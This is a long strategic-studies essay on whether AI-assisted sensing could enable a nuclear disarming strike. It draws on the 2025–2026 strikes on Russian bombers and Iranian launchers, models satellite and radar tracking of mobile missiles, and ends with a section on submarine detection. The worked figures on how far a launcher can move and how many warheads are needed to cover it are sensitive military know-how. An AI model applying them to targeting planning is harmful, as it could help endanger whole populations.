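On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched small drones from cargo trucks near Russian air bases, some more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. The operation, called Spider's Web, had taken 18 months to prepare. The service said 117 drones struck four bases and hit 41 aircraft, according to TWZ's *What We Know About Ukraine's Mass Drone Assault On Russian Bombers*.

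The losses are disputed. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the attack damaged or destroyed 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile bombers, and that Ukrainian officials later said "at least 13" aircraft were destroyed. In Reuters' *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), American officials estimated that as many as 20 aircraft were hit and around ten destroyed. If Ukraine's figures of 41 aircraft and 34 per cent refer to the same fleet, Russia had about 120 of these bombers, and losing ten would be about 8 per cent. But many Russian bombers are not fit to fly, and CSIS cites experts who think Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of those that could. The estimates range from 8 to 70 per cent depending on whether they include damaged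 aircraft and bombers that were already unable to fly.

The drones struck all four bases at about the same time, as a disarming strike would have to. Ukraine could do this because a parked bomber is a far easier target than a hidden missile. It is large and unarmoured, and it stands in the open at a known base, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Drones released from a truck near the base also leave the bomber's crew almost no time to take off. The coalition in Iraq had the weapons to destroy a Scud launcher but could not find one. Ukraine knew where the bombers were, but its covert agents took 18 months to get explosives close enough to reach them.

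Automated guidance may have helped in the last minutes. Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* describes the attack as part of a new era of warfare that combines AI, autonomous weapons and precision guidance, but this is a general claim about the period. The security service said it used first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers using video from an onboard camera. Software that could recognise an aircraft and finish the approach alone would be useful when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The operation hit one aircraft for every three drones by Ukraine's count, and one for every six by the American count, so better guidance could have considerably increased the number of aircraft hit, though Ukraine would still have had to smuggle the drones in.

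The attack did not hit Russia's silos, mobile missiles or submarines, so Russia kept its second-strike capability whichever estimate of the bomber losses is right. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence of how a state would behave if an attack threatened its whole nuclear force.

### Israel's twelve days against Iran's launchers

Iran keeps most of its missiles and launchers in "missile cities", tunnel complexes deep under mountains. Israel had no weapon that could destroy the tunnels, but the launchers have to drive out of them to fire. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *The 12 Day War, Part II* (2025), a missile analyst's blog post, describes how Israel used this weakness in the war that began on 13 June 2025. If attacked by surprise, Iran planned to gather its missile commanders in one bunker outside Tehran. Israel bombed the bunker once they were inside. Its aircraft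 and special forces destroyed air defences in western Iran, and strikes on tunnel entrances sealed the missile bases nearest the Iraqi border for the rest of the war.

Iran had reportedly planned to retaliate with about 1,000 missiles at once. Its first substantial attack came 16 hours after Israel's, and it fired only about 200 missiles that night. The blog's author thinks damaged communications probably kept Iran from coordinating its bases.

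Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers within a few days, which CSIS estimates was a third of the pre-war force. The analysts Grajewski and Panda estimated in *Foreign Affairs* that Israel eliminated about half of Iran's roughly 400 launchers over the whole war, according to Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs Details How Iran's Missile Launches Handed Israel a Strategic Advantage*. Iran still fired roughly 500 missiles in 12 days.

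These accounts attribute Israel's success mainly to air control, spying and long preparation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) emphasises air superiority, which Israel had spent more than a year building. In April 2024 Israel hit the radar of a Russian-made S-300 air-defence battery near Isfahan, and that October it attacked more S-300 units and two early-warning radars. The remaining defences were poorly connected, so operators had to pass warnings from one system to another. After Israel destroyed more radars in its opening strikes, its aircraft could wait above the tunnel exits. CSIS adds that Israeli agents had penetrated Iran's military and smuggled attack drones into the country. AI may have helped analysts sort the intelligence beforehand, but it could not have kept aircraft over Iran if the air defences had worked.

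Israel's attack would have failed badly as a disarming strike. Israel had surprised Iran, killed its commanders, sealed several bases and won control of the air over much of western Iran, but Iran still launched about 200 missiles on the first night. Analysts have identified 50 to 60 impacts from the roughly 500 missiles Iran fired during the war. If the first 200 had carried nuclear warheads and reached the ground at the same rate, 20 or more would have exploded in Israel.

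The 16-hour delay is more worrying for a nuclear state than the number of launchers lost. An attacker with enough weapons could use those hours for a second and third wave of strikes. Iran suffered the delay partly because it kept its launchers in tunnels in peacetime and had no arrangements that survived the loss of its commanders.

### The second hunt in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, describes the risk to a missile crew at each stage of a launch. The soldiers can load the missile and enter its targeting data in as little as an hour, inside a tunnel. They then drive out, and at a site they have prepared and trained on, they can set up and fire in as little as ten minutes. On a roadside or in a field, they may need 30 minutes more to steady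 the truck and recalculate. When the missile launches, satellites detect its heat and pass the launch position to drones and fighter jets overhead.

The attackers collapsed some tunnel entrances and seem to have left others open, so that they had fewer exits to watch. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said crews were "being caught as they are emerging from the tunnels". By 9 March Israel claimed that more than 300 launchers had been destroyed. The United States said Iranian launches had fallen by almost 90 per cent in four days.

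Progress then slowed. Israeli officials said 60 per cent of the launchers had been destroyed one week and about two-thirds the next, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), and launches at targets in the Gulf levelled off at about 21 a day. Mauro Gilli, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, had expected the hunt to become harder for Iran over time, because more aircraft would be chasing each remaining launcher. The levelling-off suggests that this was at least matched by another effect, which is that the launchers that survive the first week tend to be those whose crews hide best, and crews improve with experience. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment thought Iran might be saving its launchers by firing less often and relying more on drones. An attacker who destroyed half a force quickly would therefore be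 wrong to assume that the other half would be destroyed at the same rate.

Later estimates differed partly because they counted different things. In April, Britzky, Bertrand and their CNN colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* that American intelligence thought about half of Iran's launchers were intact, a total that may have included launchers trapped underground. Israel excluded those and thought only 20 to 25 per cent were operational. The CNN report also cites two sources who said that crews had often managed to fire and drive away. A month later, *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, gave a higher American figure.

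| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Iran's launchers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Israel | 60% destroyed | The Express Tribune |
| 12 March | Israel | About two-thirds destroyed | The Express Tribune |
| Early April | United States | About half intact, possibly including buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
| Early April | Israel | 20–25% operational, excluding buried ones | Britzky and colleagues |
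| Early May | United States | About 70% still in Iran's hands | The Irish Times |

If both April estimates were right and differed only over buried launchers, between a quarter and a third of Iran's pre-war force was stuck behind blocked entrances. American commanders had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so they had often sealed the entrances without destroying what was inside. By May Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile sites. If the April figure of 50 per cent already included every buried launcher, digging them out would not explain the rise to 70 per cent, so Iran must have repaired or replaced launchers, or American analysts must have corrected an earlier mistake.

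Even after months of surveillance, it was unclear how many missiles Iran had left. In November American officials put the number at 1,500 to 2,500, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's armed forces, said such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". A leader planning a disarming strike would have to rely on such an estimate before attacking and could not correct it afterwards.

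The war also offers some evidence about leaders' confidence, which James Johnson's argument depends on. On 9 March President Donald Trump said that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". The Irish Times reports that the intelligence from May suggested Trump and his military advisers had overestimated what American strikes could do to the missile sites. Wartime boasts are poor evidence of what leaders privately believe, and the newspaper does not attribute the mistake to AI. But underestimating the enemy's surviving weapons is the mistake that would matter most before a first strike.

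### What the Maven system added

The best-documented use of AI in the 2026 Iran war is the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to combine intelligence and manage targets. It runs on software from the American company Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article (O'Connor, 2026), reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Within a month the total had reached 13,000.

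A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. That figure covers targets of every kind, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so it does not measure success against launchers. It also does not measure how quickly a force can hit a target after detecting it, because a force can hit 1,000 buildings in a day from a list drawn up months earlier. Hitting a launcher that is exposed for ten minutes requires a short delay between detection and impact.

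AI could shorten that delay by searching video, radar and intercepted signals faster than analysts can. In Iran, though, the attackers often had armed drones waiting overhead, and The Irish Times reports that they could order strikes almost instantly. That left little delay for AI to remove. Faster analysis should matter more to an attacker who doesn't control the air and has to guide missiles from far away with satellite images.

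Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, reportedly told Washington that by July the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Yet two months earlier American intelligence had concluded that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers. A target list contains only what the attacker has found and considers worth hitting. Software that speeds up strikes gets the attacker through the list sooner, but launchers that are not on it could still be used to retaliate.

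On the first day, a strike based on an out-of-date target list hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's figures. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the military had not updated its record. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, while the retired general David Petraeus believed that a person made the final decision, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so it remains unclear how much the software contributed to the mistake.

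The record was wrong even though the school had a fixed address, and a mobile launcher's recorded position can go out of date in minutes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchecked assumptions. In a disarming strike, such errors would send warheads to empty garrisons.

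Comparing the two campaigns in Iran does not show how much AI helped. Israel destroyed between a third and a half of the launchers in 12 days in 2025, and claimed to have destroyed 60 per cent in about a week in 2026. But in 2026 the United States took part from the first day, Iran's air defences had already collapsed once, and Israel had learned from the earlier war how Iranian crews behaved. A fair test would give the same sensor data to analysts with and without AI software, then compare how many launchers each group found and how quickly.

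### How a nuclear-armed defender would differ

Iraqi and Iranian crews had to keep firing for weeks to have any effect. Each launch revealed a position, and each return to base for another missile gave the attackers another chance to hit the launcher. A nuclear launcher may need to fire only once, and by the time a satellite detects the heat of its missile, the attacker has failed to prevent the launch. The share of launchers destroyed over a whole war therefore overstates the share an attacker could have destroyed before the first launch.

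Other differences favour the attacker. The forces hunting launchers in Iraq and Iran used conventional weapons, which have to land on or very near a launcher to destroy it. A nuclear warhead can wreck an unarmoured launcher from much farther away, so the attacker doesn't need to know its position as precisely. Nuclear weapons could also make up for a shortage of bunker-busting bombs. An attacker that believed its national survival was at stake might commit far more of its forces than the United States did in Iran.

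An attacker would also need control of the air to repeat what Israel did. CSIS thinks such control "cannot be assured" in a war between the United States and China, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks a similar campaign against China's missiles seems infeasible. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and underground missile bases, looks more exposed. The institute rates its air defences "as bad if not worse than Iran's", though its mountains make low-flying aircraft harder to detect.

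The institute expects North Korea to draw a dangerous lesson from Iran, which is to send its launchers out of their bases early in a crisis and fire first if war begins. North Korea was already moving in this direction, with hundreds of mobile launchers and new early-warning systems. Dispersing early makes a disarming strike harder, but it can also look like preparation for an attack. Here, air power and good intelligence cause the fear of losing weapons that Johnson describes, with or without AI.

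Iran's missile force was slow to respond in 2025 after Israel killed its commanders, but in 2026 it kept firing after losing much of the country's leadership. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute in London said in the Financial Times' *How Iran keeps firing missiles under bombardment* (2026) that Iran seemed to have prepared long ago for the loss of its leaders, and that commanders in the field knew how to act without instructions. If a nuclear state prepared its crews in the same way, an attacker would gain less by killing its leaders, but a local commander who had lost contact with the capital could start a nuclear war by mistake.

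## Tracking the mobile nuclear missiles of China, Russia and North Korea

An attacker could not count on keeping armed drones over China or Russia the way American and Israeli forces did over Iran. It would have to search mostly from space and strike with missiles fired from far away. That takes longer, and a launcher can keep driving in the meantime.

An attacker has to complete five steps for each launcher: detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, keep track of it, pass its position to a weapon, and strike before it has moved too far. The launcher survives if any step fails, so the chance of destroying it is the success rates of the five steps multiplied together. With invented rates of 97, 95, 95, 99 and 95 per cent, that chance is 82 per cent. If software made identification perfect, it would rise only to 87 per cent. The chance of destroying all of 20 launchers, assuming independent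 outcomes, would rise from 2 to 6 per cent. AI would have to improve several steps, or one very weak step, to make much difference.

### What AI speeds up in the hunt

Tracking mobile missiles begins years before a war. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, describe how intelligence agencies locate missile bases, learn which routes the crews patrol and map their communications. AI is well suited to this work because there are huge numbers of old images to search and analysts have time to correct mistakes. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, report that private analysts using commercial satellite photographs had already found many likely Chinese launch sites, which have a distinctive loop where the launcher turns round. Software could search the whole country for these loops, but a crew that can fire from any roadside doesn't need a prepared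 site.

In a crisis the attacker first has to detect vehicles that might be launchers. Synthetic aperture radar can do this at night and through cloud, when ordinary cameras cannot. The satellite combines echoes from successive points along its orbit to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It can also pick out moving vehicles, because an echo from something approaching or receding returns at a slightly different frequency. Lieber and Press note that civilian radar satellites can scan a strip about 150 kilometres wide and detect moving trucks in it. AI can process the echoes faster, but it cannot detect a launcher while no satellite is overhead.

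AI probably helps most with identification. Sensors that cover a wide area usually produce images too coarse to show what a vehicle is, so the attacker has to point a sharper sensor at each possible launcher. Software can rank these candidates and compare the new images with old ones in seconds. China's DF-31A missile is easier to recognise than an Iraqi Scud was, because its launcher is the largest vehicle on Chinese roads, according to Glaser and Fetter, and travels with command and support vehicles.

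Keeping track of a launcher is harder than finding it once. When sensors lose sight of it, software can work out which roads it could have taken and look for a matching vehicle further on. This works on an empty road, but if the launcher enters a tunnel and several similar trucks come out, the software may be unable to tell them apart.

Early spy satellites dropped canisters of film, which aircraft caught in mid-air and flew to a laboratory, so an image could take weeks to reach an analyst. Satellites now send images almost instantly, and most of the remaining delay comes from analysis and the decision to fire. AI can shorten the analysis, but it could shorten the decision only if leaders were willing to trust its conclusions when approving nuclear strikes.

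Better image analysis does not shorten the last step of a strike, the missile's flight to its target. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), Li, an arms-control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that a submarine-launched missile takes 14 minutes to fly 4,000 kilometres and that moving the submarine closer saves only a minute or two.

### How far a launcher can get before impact

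A launcher that moves at 40 km/h and was last seen 30 minutes before impact may be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, covering that area takes more than 44 warheads, because the circles have to overlap to leave no gaps. The area grows with the square of the delay between sighting and impact, so cutting the delay to five minutes shrinks it to about 35 square kilometres.

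The 3-kilometre radius is only illustrative, but it is close to the 2.875 kilometres Li uses for a 100-kiloton warhead against a typical road-mobile missile. Li's figure comes from a 2001 study of American nuclear war plans by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. To allow for overlap, Li counts each warhead as covering 2r², the largest square that fits inside its circle, or about 16.5 square kilometres. With that area, a 30-minute delay requires 76 warheads instead of 44.

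Roads change the result. Li estimates that a loaded DF-31 launcher weighs about 56 tonnes, and it cannot drive across open country. If R is the distance it can travel and d is the length of road per square kilometre, the attacker has to cover dπR² kilometres of road. A warhead that explodes over a road destroys launchers along 2r of it, or 5.75 kilometres. The number of warheads is therefore:

n = dπR² / 2r

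Li used China's average at the time, 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre. The table applies these formulas to a launcher moving at 40 km/h. The last column assumes a single road with no junctions, along which the launcher may have gone in either direction.

| Delay before impact | Area it could be in | Warheads for the whole area | Warheads for average roads | Warheads for a single road |
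|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 sq km | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 minutes | 274 sq km | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,257 sq km | 76 | 37 | 7 |

Li's own range for the 14-minute flight is 8 to 16 warheads per launcher, with a slightly lower upper end because Li rounds the flight time down. Glaser and Fetter estimate a few to a dozen for a launcher moving in a predictable direction along a highway. A denser road network raises the number towards the figure for the whole area, and China has built many roads since Li wrote. Larger warheads lower the number because the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. A 455-kiloton warhead would reach about 4.8 kilometres, so 28 of them would cover the same area as 76 of the smaller ones.

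Launchers in mountains are the easiest to destroy after a sighting because roads there are few and slow. If a launcher moves at 20 km/h, Li's requirement falls to between two and four warheads. But mountains also block radar, so these launchers may be the hardest to sight.

The table shows how much AI could contribute. Suppose the 30-minute delay consists of 14 minutes of flight and 16 minutes of analysis and decision. If AI and a very quick decision cut the 16 minutes to one, the area falls to 314 square kilometres and the number of warheads required falls from 76 to 19. That is a large reduction, but almost all of the remaining delay is flight time, which faster computing would not shorten. To reduce the number further, the attacker would need weapons already close to the launcher, or missiles that can accept a new target position during flight.

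Li concluded that mobility alone would not protect China's missiles. The United States would need a few hundred warheads to attack 20 launchers in known positions, and it then had 1,632 of the 100-kiloton type on submarines. China's force has since grown enough to undermine that conclusion. China now has 132 mobile launchers of intercontinental range, and attacking them with 8 to 16 warheads each would take 1,056 to 2,112 warheads. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads in total. The United States would also need several hundred for China's silos, so it could no longer make up for slow tracking by firing more warheads at each launcher.

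### North Korea as the most favourable case for an attacker

Lieber and Press tested their argument on an imagined American-led attack on North Korea's mobile missiles. They assumed that the launchers sit in hardened shelters in peacetime and that some disperse during a conflict. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, summarises the results. Twenty radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Four radar drones outside the country's airspace and four inside it could watch about 97 per cent of the roads continuously.

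Fifty evenly spaced passes a day would be 29 minutes apart. By the next pass, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be 19 kilometres away, and analysis and missile flight would give it more time to move. The satellites could find launchers but would repeatedly lose them. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* argues that earlier studies play down regular gaps of tens of minutes. The North Korean case therefore depends heavily on the drones, four of which have to survive inside enemy airspace.

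The 97 per cent figure is the share of roads in view, not the share of launchers an attacker would find. A radar set to detect movement does not register a launcher parked in a tunnel, and crews who knew which 3 per cent of the roads were out of view could stay on them. Loss adds that the analysis assumes the attacker recognises every launcher in view, which leaves out the work of turning sensor data into targets.

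These objections weaken the result but do not refute it. North Korea is small, its air defences are poor, and the United States would have other sources, including intercepted signals and sensors hidden near roads. An attacker might well find most of the launchers. But if each of 20 launchers had even a 3 per cent chance of escaping, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one escaped.

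The figures do not apply to larger countries, as Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that Ludvik (2017) points out in *Article Review 88*. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, so scaling by area alone would raise the number of drones from eight to about 640, many of them flying over some of the strongest air defences in the world. Lieber and Press expect rich countries to be able to keep their forces survivable, at considerable cost, and poorer ones with advanced enemies to find it increasingly difficult.

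### Radar satellites over China and Russia

Li examined whether satellites could track China's mobile missiles, as drones might track North Korea's. The study assumed a planned American constellation of 21 radar satellites at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres. Each could observe a given point for about 13 minutes before the next took over, which in theory would give almost continuous coverage.

Li then examined how a launcher's surroundings would affect that coverage. Buildings and hills can block the radar's view when the satellite is near the horizon. When the satellite is almost directly overhead, the radar cannot pick out moving vehicles because the echo from the ground is too strong. On a street with three-storey buildings close to the road, the radar could detect the launcher only when the satellite was between 51 and 70 degrees above the horizon. Li put the chance of detection there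 at about one in four, slightly higher on a road between steep hills, and close to zero on a road lined with trees.

Movement can hide a launcher too. The radar detects a vehicle by its speed towards or away from the satellite, so one that drives at right angles to the line of sight looks stationary. On a straight road this lasts between 36 and 100 seconds, long enough to travel a few hundred metres. Something similar happens at almost every turn. If a launcher turns at a busy junction, the radar may be unable to tell it from the other trucks afterwards.

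China could also make the launcher reflect less radar energy. A box with flat, slightly tilted sides would send most of the radar beam away from the satellite. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so a satellite has to be closer to detect a weaker reflector. Each satellite would then cover less ground, and the attacker would need more of them.

| Launcher's radar reflection | Satellites needed for the same coverage |
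|---|---|
| 10 square metres (no stealth) | 21 |
| 2 square metres | 50 |
| 0.2 square metres | 200 |
| 0.01 square metres (theoretical limit) | 2,139 |

Two later analyses came to similar conclusions. Glaser and Fetter thought mobile missiles had the advantage over space radar. In *Hide and Seek*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MacDonald evaluated ways to defeat tracking by space-based radar and found that several were cheap or already available. He judged it unlikely that current or future radar constellations would seriously threaten the ability of mobile missiles to survive.

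Of the assumptions in these studies, AI could most plausibly overturn the one about cost. Planners of an earlier American programme, cancelled in 2000, had hoped to pay about $100 million per satellite. At that price, 200 satellites would cost $20 billion and 2,139 would cost $214 billion. Glaser and Fetter estimated that radar coverage of China's deployment areas would cost $100 billion or more, and they did not expect the cost to fall much because the technology was mature. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects AI to automate so much design and production work that unit costs fall by orders of magnitude. If satellites became a hundred times cheaper, 2,139 of them would cost about $2 billion.

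More satellites would also weaken some of Li's other countermeasures. With several in view, at least one is more likely to have a clear view down the street or to be ahead of the launcher instead of beside it. Tree cover is a harder problem at the short wavelength Li assumed. Longer wavelengths penetrate foliage better but give coarser images. Pimpale concludes that satellites and AI image analysis could locate most dispersed launchers, but that defenders could respond fairly quickly with tunnels and decoys.

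Cheap satellite cameras may threaten China's mobile missiles sooner than radar does. Glaser and Fetter wrote when start-up companies were beginning to build small imaging satellites, some for about $100,000 each including launch. They thought the United States might soon be able to photograph the whole Earth almost continuously, in enough detail to identify and follow large vehicles. AI would be essential because analysts could not look at so many pictures. Cameras need daylight and clear weather, but missile crews that could move safely only at night or under cloud would lose much of the benefit of being mobile, and an attacker would know when to expect them on the roads.

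Intercepted signals can also reveal a launcher's location. According to work by Long and Green that Glaser and Fetter cite, the United States invested heavily in intercepting Soviet signals to locate mobile missiles during the Cold War and had some success. China could counter this by sending messages in short bursts or using landlines. But crews still have to receive orders, and each way of staying silent makes them slower to respond.

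Russian launchers patrol largely in forest, where Li's estimate of almost no detection would apply. Glaser and Fetter describe keeping some armed launchers in the field as standard Russian practice, whereas Pimpale treats both Russian and Chinese launchers as garrisoned in peacetime. The disagreement matters for a surprise attack because launchers in garrison are fixed targets that hardly need tracking. If even a few Russian launchers are always in the forest, the attacker has to be able to track them before it can attack at all.

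### Telling a launcher from a truck

Software also has to recognise a launcher once a sensor has it in view. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, argue that software could not do this reliably enough for a disarming strike. (Johnson here is the computer scientist Joseph Johnson, not James Johnson.) Developers have millions of pictures of ordinary trucks but few of missile launchers. If one training picture in a thousand shows a launcher, a program that never reports one is right about 99.9 per cent of them. Developers can add artificial pictures of launchers, but the program may then mistake ordinary trucks for the artificial launchers.

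Part of Loss and Johnson's argument is now out of date. Developers can instruct a program to treat a missed launcher as far worse than a false alarm, and current image models need fewer examples of a new object because they have already learned from vast general collections of images. Loss and Johnson also use the travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through many cities, to show that computing demands can rise very steeply as a problem grows, but recognising a truck does not require that kind of search.

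Because launchers are rare, even a well-trained program can produce far more false alarms than correct alerts. If there were 100 launchers among a million heavy trucks, a program that recognised 99 per cent of launchers and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of trucks would produce 99 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. No attacker could fire several warheads at all 1,099 vehicles. If better software cut the false alarms a hundredfold, only 10 would remain, and the list would be short enough to check with other sensors. That improvement would help an attacker far more than faster analysis would, although the one launcher the program missed could still fire.

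Loss and Johnson's stronger argument is that the attacker cannot test the system properly. A company can release a recognition program, watch it fail and correct it. But a disarming strike happens once, against an opponent that has been trying to make the program fail and may have saved its best methods for the day of the attack. Exercises measure how well the program recognises the launchers and tricks that the attacker's own side has thought of.

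### Whether AI helps deception more

The defender has many possible countermeasures. China has reportedly built a large network of underground facilities, where launchers could wait out an attack before driving to a launch site. A defender could also send out decoys, jam radar satellites or shoot them down. Shooting them down would blind the attacker, but might also convince it that a nuclear launch was coming.

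Image-recognition software can also be fooled. In 2017, Google researchers printed a sticker that, placed beside a banana, made a program report a toaster. Other researchers have since used printed patterns to hide cars from programs that scan aerial photographs. A pattern on a launcher's roof might hide it too, though a person looking at the picture would still see a large truck with an odd roof. Such patterns work best if the defender knows how the program was built, and they would do little against radar. The defender could also tamper with the program's training pictures so that it learned to ignore a certain kind of launcher.

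Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help deception more than detection. A system that interprets sensor data is only as good as the signals it receives, and the other side can use AI to work out which false signals would mislead it. Decoys also increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. At eight warheads per target, 132 launchers require 1,056 warheads, and 132 convincing decoys would double that. The attacker has to see through nearly all the decoys, because the defender needs only a few surviving launchers to retaliate.

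Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, is less confident that mobile missiles can stay hidden. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he argued that technology was giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear forces "even though they are mobile". In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he compares such tracking to car insurance. American insurers offer a discount to customers who install a phone app that records their speed, braking and routes, and can tell from the data whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken expects armed forces to track moving targets similarly, by combining AI with hacked phones, cyber intrusions, satellites and drones.

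Combining several kinds of sensors is a serious answer to decoys, because each additional kind makes a convincing decoy more expensive. A plywood launcher might fool a camera, but it would also need the right escort vehicles, radio traffic and fuel deliveries, and a crew whose phones stop transmitting at the right time. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* makes the same point about radar and optical satellites, which a defender now has to defeat at the same time.

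The insurance comparison is limited because drivers install the app to get a discount, while a missile force can ban phones or have its crews carry them along false routes. Bracken's method should work best against signals the defender doesn't know it is giving off, and may stop working once the defender finds out.

Lieber and Press give a different answer, calling concealment a "fail deadly" strategy. A silo's owner can estimate how much blast the concrete will withstand, but the owner of a hidden launcher cannot tell whether an enemy has found a way to track it. The force could go from highly survivable to completely vulnerable almost overnight, and its commanders might not notice. Relying on clever decoys would create the same problem, since an attacker who had learned to recognise them would have every reason to keep that secret.

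The attacker therefore does not know whether some of the launchers it detects are decoys, nor does the defender know whether its decoys work. Geist's argument seems stronger for China and Russia, which have room to hide launchers, industries that can make decoys in quantity, and the means to jam or destroy satellites. Lieber and Press have the better case for North Korea, which has few roads and little control of its own airspace.

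### Deterrence that depends on the attacker's doubt

China lived with vulnerable nuclear forces for decades. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu inferred that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) described this as "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China does not have to be sure it can retaliate, as long as its opponent cannot be confident of a completely successful disarming strike.

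Glaser and Fetter quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one city would be "a catastrophic blunder". If American leaders think this way, a 10 per cent chance that one launcher escapes may deter them as effectively as the certainty that ten will.

This kind of deterrence depends partly on what the attacker believes about its sensors. Li warned in 2007 that an expensive radar system, advertised as able to track missiles continuously, could give American leaders the illusion that China's deterrent no longer mattered and encourage them to take risks in a crisis over Taiwan. An AI system that displayed every suspected launcher on a map, each with a confidence score, could have the same effect. Loss and Johnson reject the idea of a perfect strike but worry that leaders might judge an imperfect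 one "good enough", especially if they were also overconfident about missile defence.

The defender may also believe the claims made for tracking technology. In a 2020 report, Bracken predicted that better tracking would cause arms races. Li feared a more immediate response. As long as Chinese leaders trust their ability to hide launchers, they can move them without warheads on board, which reduces the risk of accident or theft. If they came to believe that the United States could follow every launcher, they might keep the warheads on the missiles.

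## Detecting ballistic missile submarines

A state that no longer expected its mobile launchers to stay hidden could still retaliate from submarines, so an attacker would have to find those too. The US Navy came close to finding the Soviet Union's during the Cold War.

### How the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

From the 1950s the US Navy laid lines of microphones, called hydrophones, on the seabed in a system named SOSUS. Soviet submarines were noisy, and low-pitched sound can travel hundreds of kilometres through deep water. Boats based in the Soviet Arctic also had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, so the Navy knew where to listen. The hydrophones gave a rough position, and an aircraft or an attack submarine then searched that area, found the boat and followed it.

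Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled of Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, quotes the remark to show how confident the Navy was. American submarines could sometimes wait near a Soviet port and follow a boat as it left, so they didn't have to search for it.

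The advantage then shrank. In the 1970s the Soviet Navy introduced missiles that could reach the United States from seas near home, so its missile submarines no longer had to pass the listening arrays. It also built quieter boats, partly because John Walker, an American sailor who spied for Moscow until 1985, had revealed how easily the Americans could hear the old ones. The noise levels of the later Soviet Akula attack submarines largely overlapped with those of the American Los Angeles class. The number of American attack submarines, which hunt missile submarines, also fell, from 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

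Modern submarines can come very close without detecting each other. In 2009 the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, submarines that both carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic.

For years Soviet commanders seem not to have known how closely the Americans were tracking their submarines. This is good evidence for Lieber and Press's warning that a country can lose concealment without noticing. But the Soviet Union eventually found out, and it recovered much of the concealment it had lost within about two decades.

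### What a sensor can pick up through seawater

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity, so a radar beam fades within about a centimetre of the surface. Blue-green light goes deeper but loses most of its strength within tens of metres, even in clear ocean water. Sound is the only signal that carries for many kilometres.

Passive sonar listens for a submarine's pumps, gears and propellers. A sound from one direction reaches each hydrophone in a line at a slightly different moment. A computer can shift the recordings to cancel those differences, then add the recordings together, which strengthens sound from that direction and weakens the rest. A longer line or a longer recording can reveal a fainter source, although the changing sea eventually blurs the signal. This gives the submarine's direction but not its distance, so the hunter has to move and take more bearings to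 work out how far away it is. To keep following the submarine, the hunter needs to be both quieter and faster than it.

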